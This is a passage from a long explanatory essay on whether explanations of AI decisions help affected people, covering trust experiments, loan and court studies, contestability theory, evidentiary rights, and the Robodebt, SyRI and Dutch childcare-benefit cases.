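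It would not prove discrimination in her case. The direction may capture more than race, and Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college also signals prestige and region. Their results are average gaps over many résumés, so they are weak evidence about any one applicant. The method also tests only the factors the examiner chooses. If the real cause was an unusual job title, editing race and gender would not reveal it.

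Access is another obstacle. Researchers can examine the activations of models that anyone can download, such as Google's Gemma, but normally only the provider can see those of a commercial model like GPT-4o. The employer that uses the model may have no more access than the applicant. The applicant can compare a rejection letter with her résumé herself, but she would need a regulator or court to obtain evidence from the model's activations and an expert to interpret it.

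## What explanations do to people's understanding and trust

An explanation can match a model exactly without helping its reader judge the decision. Researchers test this by giving groups of people different explanations and comparing what they do. The results often seem to conflict, partly because researchers use "works" for four different effects.

### What the experiments measure

Suppose Ruth's bank adds a page of reasons to its refusal letters. She may feel better informed, which researchers measure by asking her. She may become able to predict the model's decisions, which they test by showing her another application and asking what the model would decide. She may trust the model more, which they measure with a questionnaire or by watching whether she accepts its decisions. Finally, she may trust it only when it is right, which researchers call appropriate reliance. This would help her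 most, but it is harder to measure because researchers need to know which decisions were wrong.

Experiments on appropriate reliance usually involve a person who receives advice. Suppose a loan officer judges 100 applications, sees a model's recommendations, and then makes her final decisions. In 20 cases she is wrong at first and the model is right, and she switches to its answer in 16 (80 percent). In 10 other cases she is right and the model is wrong, and she keeps her own answer in 6 (60 percent). If an explanation makes her trust the model more, she might switch in 18 of the 20 cases but keep her own answer in only 4 of the 10. She would then follow the model more often but still get 22 of these 30 decisions right, the same number as before.

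*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) found a similar result with an assistant that explains an AI system's advice in conversation. Participants who trusted the system more were better at accepting its correct advice and worse at rejecting its bad advice, and the two effects cancelled out. Participants who scored higher on an objective test of how the system used its inputs did make better decisions. These are correlations, so the better-informed participants may have just been more careful.

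### A loan experiment with planted errors

*Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a study published by Britain's financial regulator, measured several of these effects in the same people. In the study, 8,860 UK adults imagined they were the applicant in five credit decisions and chose whether to accept or challenge each one. They earned money for correct answers and knew that the algorithm could make errors.

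Two of the decisions were correct, and the other three were wrongful refusals. In one refusal, the algorithm used a debt collection record that did not match the applicant's profile. In another, it used only debt collections and ignored an income of £180,000. In the last, it left out important facts such as an income of £280,000.

Everyone saw the applicant's profile and one of four explanations. One listed all the data available to the algorithm, their sources and the average values for past applicants, but did not describe how the algorithm used them. Another showed only the factors the algorithm considered, with their importance and direction. The other two combined these approaches, and one of them added the algorithm's exact rule. The table leaves out the combination without the rule.

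| Share of participants who... | List of data | Factors used | Combination with exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| thought the information was sufficient | 62% | 74% | 78% |
| felt confident about challenging a wrong decision | 72% | 78% | 76% |
| could name the most important factor | 67% | 85% | 85% |
| challenged the refusal based on wrong data | 92% | 94% | 93% |
| challenged the refusal based on one factor | 77% | 71% | 59% |
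| challenged the refusal that left out important facts | 51% | 40% | 31% |

People who were told more about the algorithm's logic felt better informed and knew more about it, but they caught fewer of its mistakes. More than 90 percent of every group accepted the two correct decisions, so the explanations changed only how people responded to the wrong ones. When only the exact rule was added to the combined explanation, the share of people who challenged the mistaken refusal based on one factor fell from 71 to 59 percent.

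Belton and colleagues suggest that people who see a rule check whether the algorithm followed it and stop asking whether the rule makes sense, but they did not design the experiment to test this. Only 34 percent of participants who saw the rule could also identify the algorithm's role, which was to flag risky applicants for manual review, compared with 46 percent of those who saw the list of data.

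The experiment has limits. The researchers called a refusal wrong if it differed from their own prediction of missed payments, but a participant could reasonably think that a debt collection justified a refusal. Real applicants also know their own finances and have more to lose than the participants did. Every group received some explanation, so the results cannot show that a refusal without an explanation would have been better.

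An earlier study found a similar problem with models simple enough to show in full. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some participants could see the model's formula, and those who saw the two-fact formula were best at predicting the model's estimates. But they did not follow the model more closely when its estimates were good, and seeing a formula made people worse at noticing when the model's estimate for an unusual apartment was badly wrong. The researchers thought the extra information had distracted participants.

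### Trust after an unfavourable decision

Most experiments on trust do not include planted errors. In November 2026, researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin reported that explanations made people more willing to accept court rulings against them. According to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release on the study, 859 UK adults imagined losing a case that a court had decided with help from AI. One group read how the AI worked, another how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation.

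On a seven-point scale, participants' confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one, and their emotional confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.60. Their intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 when they read how the AI worked, and to 4.33 when they read how it had reached the recommendation. The average participant still leaned towards appealing, since the middle of the scale is 4.

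Feeling respected accounted for 61 to 72 percent of the link between explanations and trust. People may reasonably value respect from a court, but a court can show respect without revealing anything about whether its ruling is right. An explanation with very little content might therefore have a similar effect on trust.

There is some evidence that people may trust a system even when its explanations are empty or misleading. Malin Eiband and colleagues (2019) gave 30 people recommendations from a nutrition app, some with real explanations and others with sentences that sounded like reasons but contained no information. Both groups reported similar levels of trust, although a study this small could easily miss a difference. Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani (2020) showed people with legal training explanations of a bail model that relied on race and gender. Participants were nearly ten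 times as likely to trust the model when the explanation left out those two factors and cited acceptable ones correlated with them, even though they would have rejected the model if they had known how it worked.

Explanations do not always raise trust. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.19 between explainability and trust. Differences in explainability therefore account for less than 4 percent of the variation in trust (the square of the correlation). Results differed considerably between studies.

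People's trust in a decision often depends more on its outcome than on how it is explained. Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *AI Resource Allocation*, gave 929 people scenarios in which an AI system allocated resources, and varied the outcome and how much participants learned about the process. A favourable outcome was the strongest predictor of trust, perceived fairness and acceptance. They found evidence against a general effect of transparency. In a related study of 329 people, *AI-Based Decision Making*, Esch, Fares and colleagues found that participants' views of how a university allocated course topics depended on whether the result favoured them, not on whether they believed a lecturer or an AI had decided.

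These results may be consistent with those of the Dublin study. *AI Resource Allocation* compared different amounts of transparency, while the Dublin study compared an explanation with none. Also, everyone in the Dublin study lost the case, and people who get what they want have less reason to care how the system works.

### When fewer people appeal

The value of a drop in appeals depends on which appeals disappear. A court might welcome fewer appeals because they take time and money, and a person who loses fairly may be better off understanding the ruling than fighting it.

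Suppose 1,000 people lose their cases, 100 of them wrongly, and every appeal against a wrong ruling succeeds. Without explanations, 60 percent of people appeal, whether their rulings are right or wrong. An explanation that only reassures people might lower this to 40 percent for everyone. A more informative explanation might lower it to 40 percent among people with correct rulings and raise it to 80 percent among people with wrong ones.

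| | Appeals | Wrong rulings corrected | Wrong rulings that stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 600 | 60 | 40 |
| Reassuring explanation | 400 | 40 | 60 |
| Informative explanation | 440 | 80 | 20 |

Both the reassuring explanation and the informative one reduce the number of appeals and could raise average trust. A court that looked only at appeals and trust would prefer the reassuring explanation, although it leaves three times as many wrong rulings in place as the informative one. To detect this difference, the court would have to review a random sample of the cases that nobody appealed.

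The loan experiment shows a realistic danger that explanations will discourage people from challenging wrong decisions. Telling participants more about the algorithm's logic made them less likely to challenge two of the three wrong decisions and did not change their acceptance of correct ones. The result may not carry over to court, because the participants judged several fictional applications with the data in front of them, and a person who has lost in court has other sources of advice, including a lawyer.

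Nobody yet knows how often this happens in real cases in Britain. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review published in July, found no study of how people were affected when a UK justice service used AI to help handle their legal matter. The existing evaluations relied mostly on the staff who operate the tools and on their own estimates of the time they saved.

Acceptance can be valuable in itself when a decision has no single right answer. Fulay (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested a display that showed predicted support for a policy alongside other people's accounts of their experiences. All 181 participants faced decisions that went against their preferences, but those who used the display found the decisions more legitimate and understood other people's views better. Learning why neighbours disagree is a good reason to accept losing a vote, but not to accept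 being wrongly refused a benefit.

### What affected people want to know

In most experiments, researchers choose the explanation that people receive. In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) let participants ask questions instead. They interviewed 24 people recruited from an Austrian job agency and an apartment complex with mostly retired residents. Each participant had to decide whether a system should be adopted, either an algorithm that predicts job seekers' chances of employment or a wristband that monitors older people's health. Participants had two 15-minute periods to ask questions, which a researcher answered aloud. In the second period, they also had a list of sample questions.

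Participants' questions covered the data, the system's technical details, how people would use it, and the setting it would operate in. Those who saw high risks wanted to know the intentions behind the system, while those who saw low risks asked more about how it worked. A list of SHAP values would answer few questions about intentions. Someone who suspects that an agency wants to cut spending on job seekers needs to know why it bought the algorithm and what it does with the scores.

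The participants became more confident after hearing answers to their questions, but their understanding remained shaky. Some had trouble finding the information they needed or judging how well they understood it, and some tried to leave it to others to understand. This interview study is too small to show how common these problems are, but it shows that people can feel informed and still have gaps in their understanding, even when they choose the questions.

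A study of Canadian visas shows how an organisation can call its system explainable while applicants remain unsure how it works. Canada's immigration department uses a model to sort temporary resident visa applications by complexity. The model can automatically find an applicant eligible, but only officers can refuse an application, and the department does not tell them what the model found. In its official impact assessment, the department said the algorithm was not difficult to interpret or explain. A review by Canada's National Research Council praised the department's use of a decision tree as transparent. The reviewers suggested also trying more complex models, but the department kept the tree because it was easier to explain.

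In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) compared these documents with 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about Canadian immigration. About 5 percent of the posts belonged to discussions specifically about these visas. One person described a friend who had applied for a visa to change planes in Canada, with a layover of about four hours, and had reported C$1,500 for the stay. The refusal letter said that his assets were insufficient for the purpose of his trip, but evidently did not say how much would have been enough.

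Other users tried to work out the criteria by comparing cases. They advised applicants to prove that they owned property, include a letter from their employer, and avoid any hint that they might want to immigrate. Some asked whether having a US visa would speed up the process. They also compared waiting times, because the official estimate had risen from around 210 days to more than 390. One applicant, who was pregnant, was trying to get her parents to Canada in time to support her around the birth. The department had rated the system as having "little to no impact" on people's rights and freedoms.

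These posts are not a representative sample, since people who receive a visa quickly have little reason to ask strangers for help. They also do not show that the model caused the refusals. An officer refused the traveller, so he needed the officer's reasons, in enough detail to decide whether to apply again. Even a perfect explanation of the decision tree would not have given him those. The department concentrated on explaining the software, which reviewers could inspect but applicants hardly asked about.

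### Professionals who follow an AI's advice

Affected people may also benefit indirectly if an explanation helps a doctor or an official notice a system's mistakes. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this with 457 US hospital clinicians, who read descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They were right 73 percent of the time without AI. A fairly accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and by 4.4 points when a heat map showed which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model.

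The researchers also used deliberately biased models, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. These models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. Heat maps could have revealed that a model was looking at the wrong features, but they helped little. Accuracy still fell by 9.1 points when clinicians saw them, and the 2.2-point difference was small enough to be due to chance.

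Newer evidence broadly confirms this. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles in which people classified cases. People given an AI's advice with an explanation did considerably better than people with no help (by 0.52 standard deviations), but only slightly better than people given the advice alone (by 0.09). If scores follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen person given advice and an explanation would outscore a randomly chosen person given only the advice about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 if explanations made no difference.

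Even this may be an overestimate. In studies with a high risk of bias, for instance because the researchers excluded many participants, the gain was 0.28. In the most reliable studies it was 0.05, which is not statistically different from zero. Feature attributions had a small positive effect (0.11) and counterfactuals had none (−0.02), but the differences between types of explanation could be due to chance. Haag measured only how many answers were correct, so these results do not rule out other benefits, such as helping people learn over time.

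Some explanations may help far more than the average one. Results varied between studies, and Haag concludes that much depends on how well an explanation suits the task. A counterfactual may help an applicant who wants to reapply, but it does not directly show a doctor whether the current diagnosis is right.

Explanations about fairness had little effect on reliance in a recent experiment on parole. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that 48 participants agreed with the AI in 58.9 percent of cases without such explanations and in 56.6 percent with them. Neither this difference nor the differences in confidence were statistically significant, but with so few participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The agreement rate also does not show whether people rejected incorrect recommendations, because it counts agreement with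 correct and incorrect advice together.

*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on risk assessment in criminal justice, concludes that AI tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that researchers know little about how judges respond to them. If a judge largely ignores a score, explaining it better will make little difference to the defendant.

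### Would the public give up accuracy for an explanation?

Not everyone wants an explanation if it means a less accurate decision, and preferences depend on the kind of decision. Sabine van der Veer and colleagues (2021) reported on two citizens' juries in England, each with 18 members who heard evidence and deliberated for five days. The jurors considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching kidney donors with patients, screening job applicants, and selecting offenders for a rehabilitation programme. For each use, they chose between three systems, with the more accurate systems offering less explanation.

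The jurors preferred accuracy in the two medical cases, but gave explanations equal or greater weight in recruitment and criminal justice. Those who favoured accuracy pointed to the effects of the decisions on people's lives and to more efficient services. Those who favoured explanations said people could learn from them and improve their chances next time, and humans could use them to find and correct bias.

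The jurors formed these opinions over a week of discussion, but there were only 36 of them, and they had to accept the trade-off as the organisers described it. Those who expected explanations to expose bias also relied on a benefit that experiments have not consistently found. The clinicians with heat maps failed to correct for a biased model, and the bail experiment showed that an explanation can hide bias. The jurors' other argument, that a rejected applicant can learn what to improve, does not depend on the applicant's ability to detect errors.

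Respondents in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), a public opinion study, disagreed about how far to trust AI. One wrote, "I would never rely on it in a legal dispute". Another warned against blind reliance but thought AI could help draw attention to points people had overlooked. The second respondent was describing appropriate reliance, which requires a way to tell good output from bad.

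### Designs that have helped

Explanations that improve understanding in one setting do not always do so in another. Schmude and colleagues review several attempts to help non-experts. In one, people preferred charts to text but often misread the charts, so the researchers developed a format that combined the two. In another, interactive explanations and showing how the model worked inside both helped people understand a student admissions system. When other researchers tried interactive explanations for car insurance, understanding got worse. In a test of an automated financial adviser, SHAP explanations improved neither people's understanding nor their ability to judge when to trust the adviser.

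The loan experiment suggests matching the explanation to the mistake a person might need to find. A short list of the factors used made it slightly easier to spot wrong data, possibly because there was less to check, though the researchers call this reason speculative. A full list of the available data, including what the algorithm had ignored, made it easier to question the algorithm's logic. A lender could first ask an applicant to check the few facts that decided her case, then show her which other facts played no part. Belton and colleagues did not test this sequence, and they recommend testing any explanation with consumers in the setting where they will use it.

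Another approach makes people think before they see the AI's answer. In an experiment with 199 participants, Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) compared ordinary explanations with designs that, for example, asked people to decide for themselves first or made them wait for the AI's recommendation. People followed wrong advice less often with these designs than with ordinary explanations. The designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, and participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. An organisation that chooses a design by asking people which they like could therefore reject the one that would help them most.

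## Contesting a decision and judging whether the use is legitimate

Advice to save more may be all Ruth needs for recourse, but it is based on the assumption that the bank was right. To contest the refusal, she needs evidence that the bank made a mistake.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, work out what evidence against a decision would have to show. They judge each decision by the decision-maker's own standards. Most disputes of this kind never reach a court, so an applicant who is refused a loan has to persuade the bank itself. A bank that wants to lend to people who will repay has a reason to correct its refusal of someone who would.

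### What makes a decision correct

Let y be 1 if an applicant would repay the loan and 0 if not. A decision is normatively correct if it matches y, which means that the bank lends to exactly those people who would repay. Nobody can observe y in advance, so the bank has to rely on facts about the applicant, x. Some true proportion of people with those facts would repay, and this gives a probability p(x). A decision is epistemically correct if it follows from this probability and the bank's threshold τ:

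d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, and 0 otherwise

The bank doesn't know p(x) either. Its actual decision depends on its model's estimate, p̂, and on the facts in its files, x̃, which may be wrong:

d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, and 0 otherwise

If Ruth's risk score of 0.57 is a probability of default, her predicted chance of repaying is 0.43, below the threshold of 0.5. The refusal is epistemically wrong if more than half of the people whose true circumstances match hers would repay. It is normatively wrong if Ruth herself would repay. If the model is right, 43 of every 100 people like her would repay. The bank follows its rule correctly when it refuses all 100, but 43 of those refusals are normatively wrong.

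These definitions take the bank's threshold and aims as given, so Ruth can't use them to argue that 0.5 is too strict or that the bank should never have considered her postcode.

### Errors somewhere nearby

Many scholars have hoped that explanations would help people contest decisions by exposing something absurd in the model. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on German credit data. It rejected an applicant who had asked for 1,344 Deutschmarks but would have approved her for 1,382. LIME also indicated that asking for more money helped her. She could reasonably object that a larger loan should not make her a better risk.

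Her objection would be right, but it wouldn't show that she should have got the loan. The researchers prove that when an explanation conflicts with a correct intuition, the model makes an error on some case close to hers, though not necessarily on her own. For LIME, this holds only if its simple sum matches the model well enough.

A faulty model with one input, x, between 0 and 1, illustrates the gap. An applicant's true chance of repaying equals x, and the bank should lend when x is above 0.5. The model estimates that chance as 2x for applicants whose x is below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x for everyone else.

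| True chance of repaying | Model's estimate | Model's decision | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.40 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.26 | 0.52 | Approve | Refuse |
| 0.49 | 0.98 | Approve | Refuse |
| 0.55 | 0.90 | Approve | Approve |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | Approve | Approve |

The applicant at 0.20 is told in a counterfactual explanation that she would have been successful at 0.26. She replies that she and an applicant at 0.26 are so similar that they deserve the same decision. She is right, but the bank should have refused both, so its mistake was approving the other applicant.

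For the applicant at 0.60, LIME gives x a negative weight because the model's estimate falls as x rises. The estimates are clearly wrong, yet everyone close to this applicant gets the correct loan decision. An anchor is a rule under which the output stays the same. For the applicant at 0.55, it might be that the model approves everyone between 0.26 and 0.74. This contradicts the correct rule that nobody below 0.5 should get a loan, and it reveals the wrong approval at 0.49, but the approval at 0.55 is still right. Swapping approvals and refusals produces similar examples for people a model refuses.

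Most models make some errors near most people, so a bank could not reverse every decision that has an error nearby, but it could review those decisions. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish evidence that should trigger a review from evidence that should overturn a decision. The German applicant's explanation easily meets the standard for a review. The decision tree used in her case was right in only 68 percent of test cases, while approving everybody would have been right in about 70 percent. A reviewer who followed up her complaint might have discovered this.

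Counterfactuals can do more when the complaint is about discrimination, a case Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave out. Suppose an employer rejects Kenji, who would have got the job if he had one more year of experience, or if he were white. Huang and Grote argue that the fact about race entitles him to demand that the employer revoke the decision, even if a year of experience is the smaller change. To complain of discrimination, he mostly needs to know about things he can't change, rather than the changeable things that matter for recourse.

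Sending all the relevant counterfactuals soon becomes impractical. A model might reject a Black woman and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if she were a white man. With three such yes-or-no characteristics there are seven combinations of changes to check, and with ten there are 1,023.

### When equally good models disagree

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that bear on the applicant's own case. One is predictive multiplicity, in which equally good models give the applicant different decisions. Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that determine which records each tree in a forest is trained on. If Ruth's bank retrained its forest with different random numbers, the new forest would be about as accurate and might approve her.

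Suppose the bank trains 100 forests in this way, and 65 refuse Ruth while 35 approve her. If refusal is correct, 35 forests are wrong about her. If approval is correct, 65 are wrong. The probability that a randomly chosen forest misjudges her is therefore at least 35 percent. In general,

probability of error ≥ the smaller of the two shares

The bank has to choose the forests at random and without looking at her file, or it could pick ones that agree with it.

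This result is weaker than it looks. The 35 percent is the chance that the bank's procedure produces a forest that is wrong about Ruth, not the chance that she deserved the loan. If the 65 forests are right, so was the refusal. The split shows that luck influenced her result, which is a good reason for a person to examine the file but doesn't entitle her to the loan. She would have a much better argument if 90 of the 100 forests approved her and the bank happened to use one of the other ten. Even then, the forests could share a mistake, since they learned from the same records.

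The reason the models disagree also matters. If their estimates all lie close to the threshold, between 0.48 and 0.52 for example, Ruth is a borderline applicant. If they range from 0.2 to 0.8, the bank can infer little about people like her from its records, so it has little basis for automatically approving or rejecting her.

### Wrong data and ignored facts

The simplest ground for reversing a decision is wrong data about the applicant. Suppose the bank's file lists Ruth as having one year in her current job when she has been there for six. She proves the error with her contract, the bank runs the model again, and her risk score falls to 0.46. The bank can then defend the refusal only by arguing that its own model is unreliable. If the score falls only to 0.52, the refusal stands despite the error.

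To make this argument, Ruth has to see the data and find out what the model does with the corrected version. A counterfactual is an inefficient way to find errors in the data. Huang and Grote describe a mortgage applicant, Aisha, whose bank has recorded the wrong ratio of debt to income. She would notice the error if the bank told her what ratio she needed, because her actual ratio is already lower. But the bank may send her a counterfactual about something else, so it would do better to show her the record and ask whether it is correct. Participants in the British loan experiment, who could see the applicant's profile, usually caught such an error.

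The remaining kind of evidence is a decisive fact that the model ignored. Ruth may have signed a contract for a better-paid job that starts next month, and the model has no input for future jobs. Write E for the new fact. It overrules the decision if

d(x) ≠ d(x, E)

so that the correct decision given everything known differs from the correct decision given only the model's inputs. The refusal could then follow perfectly from the facts the bank used and still be one that it should reverse. Huang and Grote give a medical example. A model predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue for Yaojun because he is vegan, and vegans often lack iron. He has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause too much iron, so the usual pattern doesn't apply to him.

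Freiesleben and colleagues support this ground with a theorem that using more facts never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. The theorem assumes that the bank knows the true probabilities with and without the new fact. But the bank has no model that includes Ruth's contract, so a loan officer has to judge how much it matters. Officers can give too much weight to a good story, and applicants will mention only the facts that help them. The theorem is a reason to listen to Ruth, but it doesn't guarantee that the officer will decide better than the model.

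### Rights to evidence and testing

The bank holds all of this evidence except the new facts. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) proposes evidentiary rights, which would let people verify their data, compare their treatment with that of similar people, and test the system with altered inputs, without filing a lawsuit. A person would have 30 days after an adverse decision to ask for access and could then run up to 50 queries on the version of the model used in her case. She would see the score, its margin of uncertainty and her rank among applicants, but not the model's internal workings. If the organisation had not kept that version, reviewers would presume in her favour.

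In Stewart's example, a hiring system gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42 when she needs 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, and the score rises to 0.71. She can appeal on this ground, and the employer has to justify the difference in scores. It might have a good reason, such as a job that requires recent training. Unlike in an ordinary counterfactual explanation, Maria, rather than the employer, chooses what to vary.

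Stewart also examined 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. Among those that had ended, people with access to evidence succeeded in 101 of 109, and people without it in 1 of 11. He warns that this does not show that access causes success, since lawyers rarely take cases they can't prove and courts may grant access more readily in strong ones. In borderline cases, he also counted plaintiffs as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, so his measure of access partly reflects the strength of the case. He did all the coding himself, and his tables are inconsistent, giving both 11 and 13 as the number of cases without access that had ended. The numbers therefore only weakly support the proposal, though it makes sense for other reasons.

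Organisations will object that applicants could game the system. Stewart replies that 50 queries cover less than 1 percent of the possible inputs to a typical model, and that American civil rights groups have sent out matched pairs of fictitious home-seekers since 1968 without the gaming that critics feared. But an applicant doesn't need to map the whole model. If incomes range up to £100,000, she can find the minimum income for approval, to within about £100, in ten queries by halving the range each time. This does little harm when the bank checks payslips. It is more serious for answers that nobody verifies, and for fraud detection, where Stewart would allow only licensed representatives to run the tests.

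The organisation could cheat too, by programming its system to behave well when it detects a test, as some carmakers did with emissions. Stewart suggests that regulators run unannounced tests.

Secrecy is a stronger objection when applicants pool their queries. A hundred applicants with 50 queries each have 5,000 in total, and with enough answers a competitor could reconstruct a model or infer personal data from it. Stewart would look for suspicious patterns across applicants, while Huang and Grote accept that protecting privacy requires a limit on queries, even though fewer queries make mistakes harder to find.

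The cost of supporting challenges is uncertain. Stewart expects testing to add less than 10 percent to deployment costs. He bases this partly on the $5 to $10 that American credit agencies spend on each dispute, but correcting a record is simpler than keeping old models available for testing. Huang and Grote would add case workers to help people choose their queries, since Yaojun might not realise that his blood disorder matters. They don't say how much expense is tolerable. Freiesleben and colleagues suggest that an organisation unable to support challenges should perhaps not automate the decision. That suggestion is persuasive for a refused benefit, but less so for a small loan that the applicant could get elsewhere.

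### Robodebt: simple and unlawful

A successful challenge corrects only one decision. If Ruth proves that the bank recorded her job wrongly, she gets her loan, but the bank may keep using a system it has no right to use. Whether the system is legitimate is a separate question, and Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that the answer may depend little on how complex the system is.

From 2015 the Australian government used Robodebt to reclaim supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. It relied mainly on a simple method called income averaging, in which it divided a person's annual income from tax records by 26 and assumed that they earned this amount every fortnight. But the law based benefits on what people actually earned in each fortnight. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job, claimed benefits and truthfully reported no income. Averaging assigns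 her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits.

Peter Whiteford, a social security expert quoted by ANU Reporter, called the averaging method "completely flawed" because many people on benefits do not have stable earnings all year. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people and that officials ignored advice about the scheme's legality. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in late 2019. A later public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, found that averaging did not produce accurate results or follow the rules for calculating income.

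People did contest these debts. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that many tribunal decisions rejected income averaging while the scheme continued. The tribunal did not publish its first-tier decisions, so one person's successful challenge did little to help others. The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, yet the government kept raising debts on averaging alone until November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's banking regulator. Even if every letter had perfectly explained the calculation, people would not have learned from it that the department had no legal right to calculate the debt that way.

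### SyRI: authorised and secret

The Dutch system SyRI (System Risk Indication) had the legal authority that Robodebt lacked. A statute allowed public bodies to combine up to 17 categories of data, including records on work, taxes, benefits, housing and debts, to identify people who might be committing welfare or tax fraud. The state kept the risk model and its indicators secret, arguing that people who knew them could change their behaviour to avoid detection. It did not have to tell people that it had processed their data, or even that it had flagged them as a risk.

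On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate purpose, but they could not establish that the intrusion was proportionate, as the Convention requires, because nobody outside the government could check how the system worked. SyRI had targeted poor neighbourhoods, and without seeing the indicators the court could not tell whether the state had done enough to prevent discrimination against people with low incomes or a migrant background.

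The court struck down the SyRI legislation partly because secrecy made it impossible to find out whether the system was fair. It did not find that SyRI's predictions were wrong. The ruling also limits the objection that disclosure helps people game the system. A state may have good reasons to hide some details from possible fraudsters, but it still has to let a court or another independent body examine them.

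Another Dutch case, the childcare benefits scandal, shows that having an official review a model's output does not guarantee that mistakes are caught or explained. The tax authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents for fraud, and the government resigned over this in January 2021. The authority used a risk model that gave some applicants a higher score because they were not Dutch citizens. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials who reviewed flagged cases were not told why the model had flagged them. They therefore could not tell parents the real reason for a suspicion or notice when it was a bad one.

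### Justification instead of explanation

Because of such problems, Łukasz Górski argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that people need a justification for a decision rather than an account of how it was reached. Nobody expects a judge to describe which neurons fired, and a description of a model's weights is similarly unhelpful to a borrower. In his view, a bank should set out the facts of the case, the relevant law and contract terms, and an argument that leads from these to the decision. It can't just cite the score, any more than a court can decide a case by noting that an expert witness had an opinion.

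This standard would have exposed Robodebt. The department could easily have described how it averaged incomes, but it could not have named a legal provision that let it treat an average as proof of a debt. Górski is also right that a borrower can contest a reason more easily than a list of weights.

A justification may have nothing to do with the decision. Suppose the bank's model raised Ruth's risk score because she had recently moved house. A loan officer then writes that the repayments would take up too much of her income and cites the bank's lending policy. The figures are correct and the policy is lawful.

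If the officer worked out the repayments herself and would have refused Ruth whatever the score, the letter gives her real reason. The model produced the same result for another reason, but it didn't decide the case. If she would have approved Ruth with a score of 0.45, the model's score decided the case and the repayments were only a respectable justification. The letter would read the same either way, but an auditor could tell which happened by looking at other applicants with equally high repayments. If the bank lent to most of those who had good scores, the repayments were not the reason for the refusals.

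The comparison with judges is therefore incomplete. A judge may start from an intuition but can still rule the other way if they cannot find good legal reasons for it. When a bank calculates the score first and then has someone write the letter, writing it provides the same check only if the writer can change the decision. Górski suggests that language models, supported by logical rules, could draft the justifications. That would make it very easy to produce convincing reasons for decisions nobody had reconsidered.

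A justification can be sincere even if the model did not follow it, as long as the organisation would reverse the decision if the justification failed. Otherwise it misleads the applicant about what she has to challenge. It would also breach the EU and US rules that require a lender to explain how it really decided. Górski himself asks for a legal justification in addition to a technical explanation, and Ruth needs both to check one against the other.

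### Facts for judging legitimacy

None of the facts that a person needs in order to judge whether a system is legitimate requires her to understand the model.

| Fact | A useful answer | An answer that settles little |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | The provision that permits this method for this kind of decision | "We comply with all applicable laws" |
| Purpose | The aim, and why these data and this prediction serve it | "To improve efficiency" |
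| Responsible official | A named post with the power to stop the system | The supplier's name |
| Evidence of benefit | Results compared with the previous method, including the cost of wrong decisions | The number of cases processed or debts raised |
| Route of appeal | Who reviews the decision, how soon, and with what power to change it | A general contact address |

Knowing a system's stated purpose helps people notice when it serves a different one. Robodebt began as a budget measure, which gave officials a reason to value the money it raised over the accuracy of the debts. It did not save money. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts its cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion after several class actions. Counting only the debts raised would have made the scheme look like a success.

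Naming a responsible official in advance also makes it easier to establish who ignored a warning. The National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated six people whom the Royal Commission had referred, and its report, *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), came out more than six years after the court ruling.

People who have all five facts may still disagree, for example about whether catching more fraud justifies combining so much personal data, but they would be disagreeing about the right question. Few people have all five facts today, because most public registers leave out the legal basis and the route of appeal, and private lenders such as Ruth's bank seldom appear in them.

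Organisations should also publish how many appeals succeed and on what grounds. If Australians had been able to read that tribunals kept rejecting income averaging, people who later received debt notices would have known that the error was probably in the calculation rather than in their payslips.

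## Whether opaque models should be explained, replaced or only tested

Ruth's bank could publish its legal basis, its purpose and the results of its appeals and still use a model whose scores nobody can follow. The bank could keep the random forest and explain each decision afterwards, replace it with a model that people can read, or keep it and rely on tests. Researchers disagree about which it should do, and some doubt that the choice would make much difference to Ruth.

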